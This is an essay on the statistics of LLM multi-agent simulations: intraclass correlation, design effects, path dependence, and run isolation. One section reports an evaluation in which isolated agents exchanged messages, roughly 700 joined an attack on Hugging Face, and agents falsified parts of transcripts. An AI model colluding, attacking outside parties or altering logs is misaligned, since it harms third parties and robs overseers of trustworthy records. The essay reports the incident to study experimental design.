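Kenny (2015), in *Dyadic Analysis*, works through an example with ten pairs of people, where MSB is 6.828 and MSW is 1.750. With m = 2, the formula gives an ICC of (6.828 − 1.750)/(6.828 + 1.750) = 0.592. To test whether this could be chance, Kenny divides MSB by MSW, which gives an F statistic of 3.90 and a p-value of 0.046. An older way of calculating the ICC from the same data gives 0.557, with a p-value of 0.078. With ten pairs, even a correlation of nearly 0.6 is on the border of significance.

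A nonsignificant ICC is not enough to justify counting agents in a small study, because the test can miss dependence large enough to matter. Kenny and his colleagues call dependence consequential when a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 10%, which for pairs happens at an ICC of about 0.45. A study needs at least 35 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an ICC of that size. With fewer, Kenny recommends presuming that the members of a pair are not independent.

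These figures do not apply to larger groups. The false-positive rate reaches 10% at a design effect of about 1.42, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.42/(m − 1) for runs of m agents. That ICC is 0.06 for eight agents and 0.0004 for 1,000. An F test at the 5% level would need about 100 runs of 1,000 agents to detect an ICC of 0.0004 with 80% probability.

A test based on a few large runs can still rule out the worst cases. With eight runs of 1,000 agents each, it would detect an ICC of 0.01 about 99% of the time. A design effect of 2 raises the false-positive rate to 17%, but the test would miss it more than half the time, so a non-significant result doesn't rule it out.

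Kenny's advice in *Unit of Analysis* is more permissive than the four-step procedure for finding the experimental unit. He would let a researcher who assigned whole classrooms to conditions use the person as the unit if she could show that the ICC is essentially zero. This condition is hard to meet with large populations, because the ICC has to be below about 0.0004 for runs of 1,000. It is easier when clusters are tiny. *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* studied 118 dogs matched with 50 handlers, found a slightly negative ICC for success, and made no adjustment for handlers who had had several dogs. With an average of 2.4 dogs per handler, even a true ICC of 0.1 would have meant a design effect of only about 1.14.

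Using the run as the unit from the start makes the preliminary test unnecessary. Glendening, who simulated groups with positive and negative dependence, treated this "never pool" analysis as always correct. If the agents are independent, it loses little precision unless there are very few runs. Comparing eight runs with five uses a threshold of 2.20 standard errors instead of 1.96, which widens the confidence interval by about 12%. With two runs per condition, the threshold is 4.30 and the interval is more than twice as wide.

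### Copies of one model, with and without conversation

Zheng and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that report estimates of ρ for language-model agents alongside a matched control without interaction. Their main model was Qwen3-122B-FP8. Each run had two groups of four agents, and the two groups received different briefs. In one scenario the agents divided a $10 million community grant, and in the other they divided a company's $5 million budget for automation and retraining. Each scenario had eight runs with conversation and five "brief-only" runs without it.

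Every agent answered the personality questionnaire before and after. It measures five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues defined an agent's drift as the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores. In the grant scenario, average drift was 1.680 with conversation and 0.762 with the briefs alone, a difference of 0.917. In the company scenario, the averages were 1.625 and 0.713, a difference of 0.912. Both differences are about 0.18 points per trait.

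Zheng and colleagues correctly compared run averages. Their 13 runs can be divided into a group of eight and a group of five in 1,287 ways. In the grant scenario, every run with conversation drifted more than every run without it, so the actual division produced the largest difference and the exact p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the company scenario, one run with conversation tied with the highest run without it, and the p-value is 0.0039. One secondary test, of whether agents could predict their peers' choices, counted agents instead of runs.

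The difference remained when Zheng and colleagues repeated the questions at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The differences were then +1.227 and +1.094, so random sampling in the final questionnaire does not explain them. The brief-only agents automatically had zero drift in this test because they received the same prompt both times. With five other models and three runs per condition, the difference averaged over the two scenarios was always positive, but it ranged from +0.094 for GPT-4.1-mini to +3.125 for Qwen3-VL-32B. One model's version changed between conditions.

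The effect attributable to conversation depends heavily on the choice of control. In the five solo runs per scenario, where agents wrote without a partner, drift averaged 1.450 and 1.425, significantly more than with the briefs alone (p = 0.0159 and 0.0079). Solo writing reproduced about three quarters of the shift. The remaining 0.230 and 0.200, which contact might explain, was not significant in either scenario. Compared with three further runs per scenario that had neither briefs nor conversation, conversation raised drift by only 0.492 and 0.646 (p = 0.030 and 0.055).

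Zheng and colleagues conclude from the main difference that interaction breaks the independence of the copies, but higher average drift does not necessarily make the agents in a run more alike. The directions of change suggest that part of the shift was common to all the runs. In the grant scenario, extraversion and neuroticism rose in all eight runs with conversation, relative to the brief-only average. In the company scenario, agreeableness fell in all eight and openness in seven. Shifts that recur in nearly every run are an effect of the configuration and do not alter ρ.

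The ICCs of the drift scores were no higher in the runs with conversation (−0.079 and 0.034) than in the brief-only runs (0.129 and 0.043). The paper's warning that counting agents could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91 is therefore based on agents that never talked to each other. Those agents also had the same two briefs in every run, so there is little reason to expect correlation among them, and the 0.129 is most likely due to chance.

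These estimates are too imprecise to show that conversation left the agents independent, either. The ICC estimate of 0.129 has a 95% interval, based on the F distribution, of about −0.04 to 0.68, which corresponds to design effects between 0.7 and 5.8. For the estimate of 0.034, from eight runs with conversation, the interval is about −0.07 to 0.36. If the two groups in a run drifted by different amounts, that difference also counts as variation within the run and lowers the ICC.

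If conversation shifts whole runs in different directions, run averages should also vary more with conversation than without it. In the company scenario, the variance of the run averages was about four times as large with conversation as with the briefs alone. In the grant scenario, it was about half as large. With eight runs in one condition and five in the other, neither ratio differs significantly from 1.

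The main reason to treat each of these populations as one unit is therefore the experiment's design. Zheng and colleagues assigned whole runs to either conversation or no conversation, and the agents in each conversing group could influence each other for 30 rounds.

A no-interaction control can still show where a correlation comes from. When starting conditions vary from run to run, only the extra correlation that appears when agents interact is due to their influence on each other. To isolate it, the control has to match the interacting runs in starting conditions, questions and number of model calls, as the solo runs did. Measuring this increase also takes many more runs than comparing averages. A researcher would need 65 to 70 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction doubled the variance of the run averages.

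## Why whole populations have to be repeated

In the common-fund experiment, one early message may have determined how 50 agents behaved. A process is path dependent if early chance events like this change how a run ends. A researcher who records one run of such a process sees only one of its possible endings, however detailed the record.

### An urn worked by hand

Partly to model infectious disease, the mathematician George Pólya introduced a path-dependent process simple enough to work out by hand. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this. Every red draw makes red more likely next time, just as an agent who repeats a proposal makes others more likely to repeat it.

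The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. Two draws can go four ways:

- red, then red: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- red, then blue: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
- blue, then red: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
- blue, then blue: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

Exactly one red draw can happen in two ways, with a total probability of 1/3. Zero, one and two red draws are therefore equally likely.

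The same is true for any number of draws. In a particular sequence of n draws, k of them red, the probability of each draw is the number of balls of that colour divided by the number of balls in the urn. The urn holds 2 balls at the first draw and n + 1 at the last, so the denominators multiply to (n + 1)!. Whatever order the colours come in, the numerators for the red draws are 1, 2, …, k, which multiply to k!, and those for the blue draws multiply to (n − k)!. The sequence therefore has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/[k!(n − k)!] sequences with k red draws, so the probability of drawing k reds in any order is 1/(n + 1), which doesn't depend on k. After 99 draws, the urn is as likely to hold 5 red balls as 50 or 95.

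Within any one urn, the share of red balls settles because each new ball changes the mix less than the one before. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw moves the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by at most about 0.001. As Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share always converges, but the limit is random. For this starting mix, the limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Economists often call this settling on a random share lock-in.

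Suppose a researcher watches one urn for 10,000 draws and 7,000 are red. For a given final share, the draws behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability, so her standard error for this urn's final share is √(0.7 × 0.3/10,000), or about 0.005. She knows this urn's final share to within a percentage point but almost nothing about such urns in general. Their final shares average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29, and she can't estimate that spread from one urn.

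The intraclass correlation (ICC) leads to the same conclusion. Two draws from one urn are both red with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 for independent draws, so their covariance is 1/12. Dividing by the variance of a single draw, 1/4, gives an ICC of 1/3. Draws from a single urn, however many there are, therefore can't estimate the average across urns more precisely than three independent draws would.

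Each repeat also has to start before the first draw. If the first ten draws include seven reds, a researcher could copy the urn at that point and continue each copy separately. The final shares of red in the copies would average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.5 and 0.29 for urns run from the start. The researcher can use the copies to measure how much the first ten draws affected the final share, but the copies all include those same draws, so they are not independent runs of the whole process.

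### Eight parallel music markets

In a real market, nobody can rerun the release of a hit song to see whether it would have flopped. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used a website, Music Lab, to run the same market several times. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Across two experiments, 14,341 people took part.

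In each experiment, a random fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people. These participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random order on a grid. In the second, the website sorted them by downloads in a single column, which made popularity harder to ignore.

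They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average difference in market share between two songs. It ranges from 0, when all songs are equally popular, to a maximum of 1. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average absolute difference in its market share across all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 10% in another differs by 8 percentage points for that pair. The market's unpredictability was the average over all 48 songs.

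A researcher can calculate the Gini coefficient from one world, but she needs at least two to calculate unpredictability. With only one, she would find a few popular songs and many unpopular ones, and could easily attribute the difference to quality.

The participants who could not see download counts needed only one world. Since they could not influence each other through the website, each person was an independent unit, and any random division of the group was equivalent to two separate markets. Salganik and colleagues split this group in half 1,000 times to measure how much two markets differ by chance alone. They made the group twice as large as each of the other worlds so that each half would be comparable in size to one of those worlds. They also used the group's download shares to measure each song's quality.

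In both experiments, success was more unequal among songs in all eight worlds where participants saw download counts than in the independent group. Each song's success also varied more across those worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The reported p-values for unpredictability are below 0.01 in the first experiment and below 0.001 in the second. Each is the share of comparisons in which a random pair of worlds differed less than a random split of the independent group, so it is not an ordinary p-value. The 28 pairs are also not independent, because they come from only eight worlds and each world appears in seven pairs. But pairs of worlds rarely differed less than the random splits did, so chance differences among independent participants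 are a poor explanation for the results.

Inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second experiment, which Salganik and colleagues attribute to the stronger social signal. This comparison is weaker because they did not randomly assign participants between the experiments. They recruited from different parts of a teenage-interest website, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. They doubt that these differences had a substantial effect.

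*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, that inverted the songs' true popularity to show participants false rankings. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. Early differences in apparent success could therefore affect later choices even when those differences had nothing to do with quality.

### Language models that agree on a name

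*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports similar variation between runs with language models. The experiments used the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose a name and are rewarded for matching. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters, and each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents could see the choices and results of their own last five meetings, but the instructions did not mention a wider population, and agents were not rewarded for agreeing with anyone outside the pair.

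Populations converged on a single letter with all four models tested, and by about round 15 with three of them. The winning letter varied between runs, though some letters won much more often than others. The experiment had 40 runs each with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 with Llama 2. Each run produces one winning letter, so the 20 Llama 2 runs average only two wins per letter and give a rough estimate of how likely each letter is to win.

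Ashery and colleagues also asked whether the preferences existed before the agents met. In a version with only the letters Q and M, they recorded 10,000 first choices from agents with empty memories (5,000 for one model). Each first choice counts as an independent observation because the agents had not yet met. None of the four models showed a significant preference, yet over 40 runs per model, the populations settled on one letter more often than the other.

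Llama 3.1's preference for M emerged over its first few choices. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in the first meeting and 48.7% in the second, neither significantly different from half. By the third, the figure was 56.3%. The model responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents with empty memories could not have revealed this difference, because it appears only after agents have met others.

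### Adding agents instead of runs

If the correlation within runs stays the same, adding agents to a population soon adds very little precision. A researcher with a budget for 1,000 agents would therefore usually learn more from twenty populations of 50 than from one population of 1,000. In Music Lab, for example, inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the time each world had about 700 participants, and Salganik and colleagues concluded that more participants would probably not have changed the results much. A larger sample in each world would have made the estimates of that world's hits more precise, but would not have shown which other songs could have become hits.

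Adding agents can also change what the population does. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied naming games with eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. They ran each combination 1,000 times with 24 agents, then varied the number of agents.

Interaction could amplify or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they were neutral. With the pair "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but populations of six or more shifted towards "gay". With "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT and Llama populations converged on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. Interviewing one agent or running the experiment with another model would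 not have predicted these results.

The outcome also became more predictable as populations grew. In GPT populations choosing between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the time with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and almost every time with 1,000. These percentages come from 100,000 runs at each size.

The urn shows how a larger starting population can have this effect. If it starts with 1,000 balls of each colour instead of one, and still gains one ball per draw, the standard deviation of the final share falls from 0.29 to about 0.01, because early streaks are too short to change the mix much. Similarly, a few chance agreements can fill most agents' memories with one word in a small naming-game population, but in a large one they mostly average out, and the agents' systematic responses determine the result.

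Above a threshold population size, every run that reaches agreement settles on the same word, so repeating the run adds little information about which word will win. But Flint and colleagues found that the threshold was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A researcher therefore cannot tell without repeats whether her population is above the threshold.

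A few repeats that agree may not be enough to show whether a population is above its threshold. With 10 GPT agents and the words "White" and "African", "White" wins 28% of the time, but five runs would still all produce the same winner about 20% of the time. A researcher who saw five such runs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the population was above its threshold.

Even when a population is predictable, its outcome may depend on how it starts. Flint and colleagues analysed infinitely large populations mathematically and found that agreement on either word was stable for many combinations of model and words. Populations that started with empty memories always moved towards the same word, but a population that started with the other word well established could keep using it. However, large Llama populations often failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or "less"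 and "more".

Flint and colleagues simulated the large populations in this study using stored probabilities from a language model, rather than running thousands of models. An agent that remembers up to five meetings, each with two possible choices on either side, has 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, then drew the simulated agents' choices from these probabilities. Querying the model for every choice would have required far more calls. In their experiment, one round with 10,000 agents contains 10,000 meetings and therefore 20,000 choices, so even ten rounds would take 200,000 calls.

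Flint and colleagues report close agreement between the stored-probability simulations and direct runs of the models, which supports the shortcut for this game. The shortcut would be hard to use for agents that exchange long messages, because there are far too many possible histories to list. When agents briefly explained their choices, preferences still emerged from neutrality and grew stronger with population size, but Flint and colleagues say that the reversal of preferences needs further testing. All their populations used identical models and allowed any agent to meet any other, so the thresholds may differ in mixed populations or on social networks.

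Population size affects behaviour, so a researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about large populations has to run several large populations or show that the outcome no longer changes with size.

### One long run instead of several

Running one population for longer can be a good substitute for repetition if the process is ergodic, meaning that the average over one sufficiently long run equals the average over many runs. For example, prices in a simulated market might rise and fall around a level that is the same in every run. If each disturbance fades within 20 rounds, the prices in rounds 1,000 and 2,000 can provide nearly independent information.

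Simulation researchers use this property in the method of batch means. They cut one long run into equal blocks, average the outcome within each block, and treat the block averages as independent observations. *To Batch or Not to Batch* (Alexopoulos and Goldsman, 2003) sets out conditions under which this works. The process must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and mixing, meaning events in the distant future are approximately independent of events in the past.

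One of their examples shows why longer blocks are more independent. Suppose each round's outcome is the sum of two random shocks, a new one and the one from the round before. Neighbouring rounds share one shock, so their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. The averages of two neighbouring blocks of 100 rounds share only the shock at the boundary, so their correlation is about 0.0025.

Alexopoulos and Goldsman find that once a process has reached its steady state, batching and separate runs estimate the average about equally well, though separate runs give more reliable confidence intervals. Batching has the advantage when runs begin with an unrepresentative start-up phase, because a single long run goes through that phase only once. If the outcome is one point too high for the first 100 rounds of every run, the average of one run of 10,000 rounds will be 0.01 points too high, while the average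 of ten runs of 1,000 rounds will be 0.1 points too high.

Studies of steady-state simulation disagree about whether one long run is more efficient than several separate runs. Whitt's *The Efficiency of One Long Run Versus Independent Replications in Steady-State Simulation* (1991) assumed that researchers would delete the start-up phase from each run. Its evidence generally favoured one long run, but in its queueing examples a moderate number of separate runs was almost as efficient, and only a large number of very short runs did badly. Glynn's *Some New Results on the Initial Transient Problem* (1995) proved that when nothing is deleted, a few long runs are eventually better than many short ones. An earlier paper, *Mean Value Estimation from Digital Computer Simulation*, found separate runs generally superior to a longer run for a large class of steady-state processes. All these methods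 are meant for processes in which every run approaches the same steady state, but runs of a path-dependent population may not.

That assumption is false for Pólya's urn. Suppose a researcher divides 10,000 draws from one urn into ten blocks of 1,000 and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the block averages. All ten averages will be close to that urn's limit, so the interval will be narrow and will contain the true average across urns, 0.5, only about 2% of the time. With a million draws, the interval becomes narrower around the same limit, so the figure falls to about 0.2%.

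She could not detect the problem from the run itself. The sequence of colours is stationary, so a check for trends over time would find no systematic drift. The urn fails the mixing condition because any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, however far apart they are. Making the blocks longer therefore does not make them independent.

Sometimes a process has a single long-run outcome but takes too long to reach it. In a variation called Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colours. Pemantle describes a case in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. The share of red balls eventually approaches 1/2 in every urn, but between the first draw and the millionth, the expected imbalance shrinks by only about 3%. Halving it would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many draws, which is more than anyone could carry out.

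In a naming game, a population can remember a name for much longer than its agents can. Each agent forgets everything older than five meetings, but new meetings keep putting the same name back into its memory. The agents' short memory therefore doesn't guarantee that the mixing condition holds. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents whose first choice did not match their partner's switched letters 97% of the time, so an agent whose memory was cleared would soon learn the established name again from the others. To erase the name, a researcher would have to clear every agent's memory at once, which amounts to starting a new run.

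Agents that keep their whole history may never reach a steady state, because the text they read keeps growing. The earliest messages also stay in that text, so the process may not be mixing either.

Extinction is the most obvious case. If a population exhausts its fish stock in round 40 of a 1,000-round run, every agent catches nothing in the remaining 960 rounds. Blocks from that period have identical averages, so a standard error calculated from them is zero. The blocks can't show how often other populations would exhaust their stock, or whether this one could have avoided it. A map or set of personalities drawn once at the start has a similar but less dramatic effect. A longer run gives a better average for that map and those personalities, but it doesn't sample new ones.

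A researcher can check whether a single long run is enough by starting several populations in very different states and seeing whether they come to behave alike. Ashery and colleagues did something similar. They started populations in full agreement on either Q or M, then added agents that always used the other letter to find out how many it took to overturn the agreement. The required share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any such agents. Populations of the other models needed at least some, so a single undisturbed run of those models would have shown only its starting letter over the period studied.

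## Keeping runs separate and choosing what to vary between them

Restarting a population gives a new independent observation only if nothing carries over from earlier runs. Otherwise the runs become correlated, as agents within a run are, and the design effect applies to runs as well as agents. Twenty runs whose outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 count as only 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about four, independent runs.

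Even fully separate runs can be too similar to support her conclusion, for example if they all use the same prompts and personas. So she has to keep the runs separate and also deliberately vary some things between them.

### What can pass from one run to another

Runs can safely share anything that never changes, such as a file that agents can read but not edit, because one run can't affect another through it. Sharing causes problems when one run can alter something that another can read. Outside conditions that change over time also cause problems, because they make runs done at about the same time resemble each other.

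| Shared between runs | How it can link them | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' long-term memory | An agent starts with notes from an earlier run | Create an empty memory for each run and inspect it before the first round |
| Files and databases | A run reads what an earlier run left behind | Restore the same saved copy before every run |
| Tool servers, such as a search service | Stored results, queues or crashes affect several runs | Start a separate server for each run |
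| Live web data | Runs on the same day see the same news and prices | Use a saved copy of the pages |
| Accounts | A provider may keep a history or a usage limit for each account | Use separate credentials and turn off memory features |
| Human operators | Someone who has watched one run handles the next one differently | Follow a written script and log every intervention |

Separate credentials also help the researcher find channels between runs that she had overlooked, because if one run tries to open another's files, the system blocks the attempt and records an error.

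These checks cover only the channels she has thought of. To look for others, she can search each run's messages, file requests and network traffic for any trace of another run. She can also plant a marker in each run by giving one agent a unique invented fact at the start, such as the departure time of a ferry from a town that doesn't exist. If that fact turns up in another run, information has passed between the two. An invented fact works better than a string of random characters because agents have more reason to repeat it. Every condition needs the same kind of marker, or the markers could cause a difference between conditions. She should also run a trial in which she copies a marker into the wrong run, to confirm that her search finds it.

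Finding no markers from other runs doesn't prove that the runs were separate, because one run can affect another without passing it any text, such as by slowing down a server that both use.

If a marker from one run turns up in another, the two runs count as one unit under the procedure for finding the independent unit. The researcher can combine them, or discard both and repeat them. She should choose before seeing any outcomes, since otherwise she could keep only the leaked runs that favour her hypothesis.

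### An evaluation in which isolation failed

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. It meant to keep the agents fully isolated from each other, but the isolation failed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents working on copies of the same task teamed up, so their trials were not independent, though an evaluation would normally count them as separate repeats.

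Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, and the formula for independent observations gives a 95% interval of about 3 percentage points on either side. The result is not an estimate of how often such an attack would happen if OpenAI repeated the evaluation.

One reason is that the percentage depends on which agents are in the denominator. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents that took part in the exchange, but those 1,200 were not a random sample of the agents that OpenAI launched. If it launched 20,000, for example, the attackers were 3.5% of the total. The 1,200 also include agents that were active at different times over several days. METR reports that on the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then exchanging messages were taking part in the attack.

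The margin of 3 points is also correct only if the 1,200 decisions were independent, but the agents were reading each other's messages. With an ICC of only 0.1, a group of 1,200 gives about as much information as ten independent agents, and the margin grows to 31 points. Estimating the actual ICC requires more than one group.

Even with the right margin, the figure would measure the share of agents that join once an attack is under way. The frequency of attacks is instead the proportion of runs in which one occurs, and a run here is the whole evaluation, with all the agents that could reach each other. METR investigated one such run, because an attack had occurred in it. That case proves that such an attack can happen, but estimating how often would require repeating the evaluation many times and also counting the runs without an attack.

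The incident also exposed a weakness in log searches. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A researcher should therefore store at least one record of each run somewhere the agents can't alter it.

### Running the conditions in random order

Some things affect every run no matter what the researcher does. A company may update its model, its servers may slow down at busy hours, or she may fix a bug halfway through. If she does all the control runs in March and all the treatment runs in April, any of these changes will look like an effect of the treatment.

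She can prevent this by interleaving the conditions. With two conditions and 20 runs of each, she makes 20 blocks, each with one run per condition, and tosses a coin for each block to decide which condition goes first. If the company updates the model after the tenth block, both conditions have ten runs with each version. Strict alternation is less safe because it can coincide with another regular pattern, so that, for instance, the control runs always start in the morning.

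Zheng and colleagues, who compared agents that talked with agents that only read a brief, ran into this problem in their early tests of a DeepSeek model. The model is named "deepseek-chat" in the files for the conversation runs and "deepseek-v4-flash" in those for the control runs, and nobody recorded the exact versions. The average difference of 0.125 points on the questionnaire between the conditions therefore combines the effect of conversation with any difference between versions. More runs of the same kind would not separate the two, and Zheng and colleagues do not treat the result as a same-version comparison.

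The version may matter a lot. When they later tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in both conditions, the conditions differed by 1.645 points in one scenario and 1.289 in the other. They had also added the brief-only runs for their other extra models after the original runs. Three of those models ran on outside companies' servers, where a similar change could have gone unnoticed.

Interleaving runs from different conditions stops a change of model version from favouring one condition, but the average then describes a mixture of versions. Researchers should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, and should always record the version, date and settings of every run.

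### What a new seed leaves unchanged

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Changing it changes the chance events in a run, such as which agents meet, but leaves the rest of the configuration as it was.

Sometimes a repeat doesn't even change the chance events. Zheng and colleagues asked agents to divide the budget at temperature zero, the least random setting. In three runs without briefs or conversation, the answers were identical word for word, so the second and third runs added no information. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which reports ten evaluations of each of several agents, found that success rates still varied at temperature zero. Temperature is also part of the configuration, because it can change the result. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero.

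Suppose the researcher with the common fund repeats her experiment with 30 new seeds per condition and finds that the reminder raises payments. She can then claim that this reminder works in this configuration. To claim that reminders make agents contribute in similar situations, she needs to test other wordings, personas, funds and patterns of contact. To claim this about language models in general, she also needs to test several models.

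New scenarios have to differ in ways that matter to the agents. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed five models the instructions from 34 published simulations and asked what each study was about. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. If agents recognise a famous game and play it as textbooks describe, ten versions with different names and payoffs may all produce the same behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also reran five published experiments under stricter designs, for instance with less leading instructions, and the reported group behaviour often vanished or reversed.

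### Thirty runs and three persona formats

A study's results can depend on a seemingly minor detail even when it uses the right unit of analysis and a reasonable number of runs. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Ye and colleagues instructed both agents to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. They wrote this persona in three formats they considered equivalent in meaning: prose, a bulleted list and a table. They ran each condition 30 times and used the run, not the agent or the round, as the unit of analysis.

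With GPT-5.2, pairs with the bullet points cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs with the prose. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format hardly matters.

Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports GPT-5.2 cooperation rates of 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullet points. The difference of 75.2 points has a 95% interval from 62.0 to 88.3, which implies a standard error of about 6.7 points. A hundred times as many runs would reduce that error to about 0.7 points but leave the gap between the formats at roughly 75. Two teams using different formats could both report their cooperation rates accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.2 cooperates.

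The follow-up also shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 is less stable than the first paper suggested. The 1-point gap was between prose and bullet points, but the largest gap between any two of the three formats was 7.7 points.

Testing agents one at a time would not have shown how large the problem was. Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four simple programmed opponents, such as one that always cooperates. In those games, switching GPT-5.2 from prose to bullet points changed cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The effect was also larger when agents interacted for the Claude and Gemini models, by 46 and 29 points, but it was about 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. A researcher therefore has to check her prompts in whole populations.

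Ye and colleagues' other experiment shows why contact networks need to be redrawn. In each run, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. The experiment compared three networks that differed in homophily, the tendency of connected agents to hold similar opinions. In the least homophilous network, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 54% in each of the other two. Ye and colleagues conclude that a modest increase in homophily is enough to turn mostly mixed interaction into something like an echo chamber.

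As described, the design had only one network for each level of homophily, and all runs at that level shared it. The 30 runs per network show convincingly that the first network differs from the other two. They are weaker evidence that homophily is the reason, because any two networks also differ in who is connected to whom. Comparing outbred with inbred mice using a single strain of each has the same problem. Ten networks per level with three runs each would also take 30 runs per level, and would support the claim about homophily much better.

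The two papers report different results on which design choices matter for GPT-5.2 in this experiment. In the first, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of same-side interactions by 2.6 percentage points, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the second, the number of posts changed the share by an insignificant 0.6 points, and activity had a significant effect of 3.2 points. The second paper uses different statistical tests, but the estimated effect of the number of posts also shrank. Researchers should therefore be cautious about skipping a check because an earlier study found no effect.

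### Seed, scenario and model components

To work out how much each kind of variation contributes, a researcher can write a run's outcome as an overall average plus three random parts, one for the model, one for the scenario and one for the seed. Here "scenario" covers everything she redraws apart from the model and the seed, including prompts, personas and networks. If she uses a models, puts each one through the same b scenarios, and runs every combination r times, the variance of her overall average is

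σ²(model)/a + σ²(scenario)/b + σ²(seed)/(abr).

The number of runs per combination, r, appears only in the last term, so running more seeds cannot reduce the variance below σ²(model)/a + σ²(scenario)/b. The formula also works for a treatment effect if every combination includes both conditions. The three components then measure variation in the effect rather than in the outcome.

Suppose the standard deviation of the outcome is 12 percentage points between models, 8 between scenarios and 10 between seeds. These invented numbers show how the standard error depends on both the design and the claim.

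| Design | One configuration | This kind of situation, one model | Models in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 model, 1 scenario, 30 runs | 1.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| 1 model, 1 scenario, 300 runs | 0.6 | 8.0 | 14.4 |
| 1 model, 30 scenarios, 1 run each | 10.0 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 5 models, 6 scenarios, 1 run of each combination | 10.0 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

With one scenario, going from 30 runs to 300 reduces the standard error by two thirds for a claim about that configuration but barely reduces it for the broader claims. Spreading the original 30 runs over 30 scenarios reduces the standard error for a claim about this kind of situation from 8.2 points to 2.3.

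Scenarios may affect some models more than others, as the persona format did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This adds a term missing from the formula, σ²(model × scenario)/(ab), which extra seeds cannot reduce either.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in real data from 22 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for ranking models. Each agent works alone and consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models regardless of scaffold. The second range is lower because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another.

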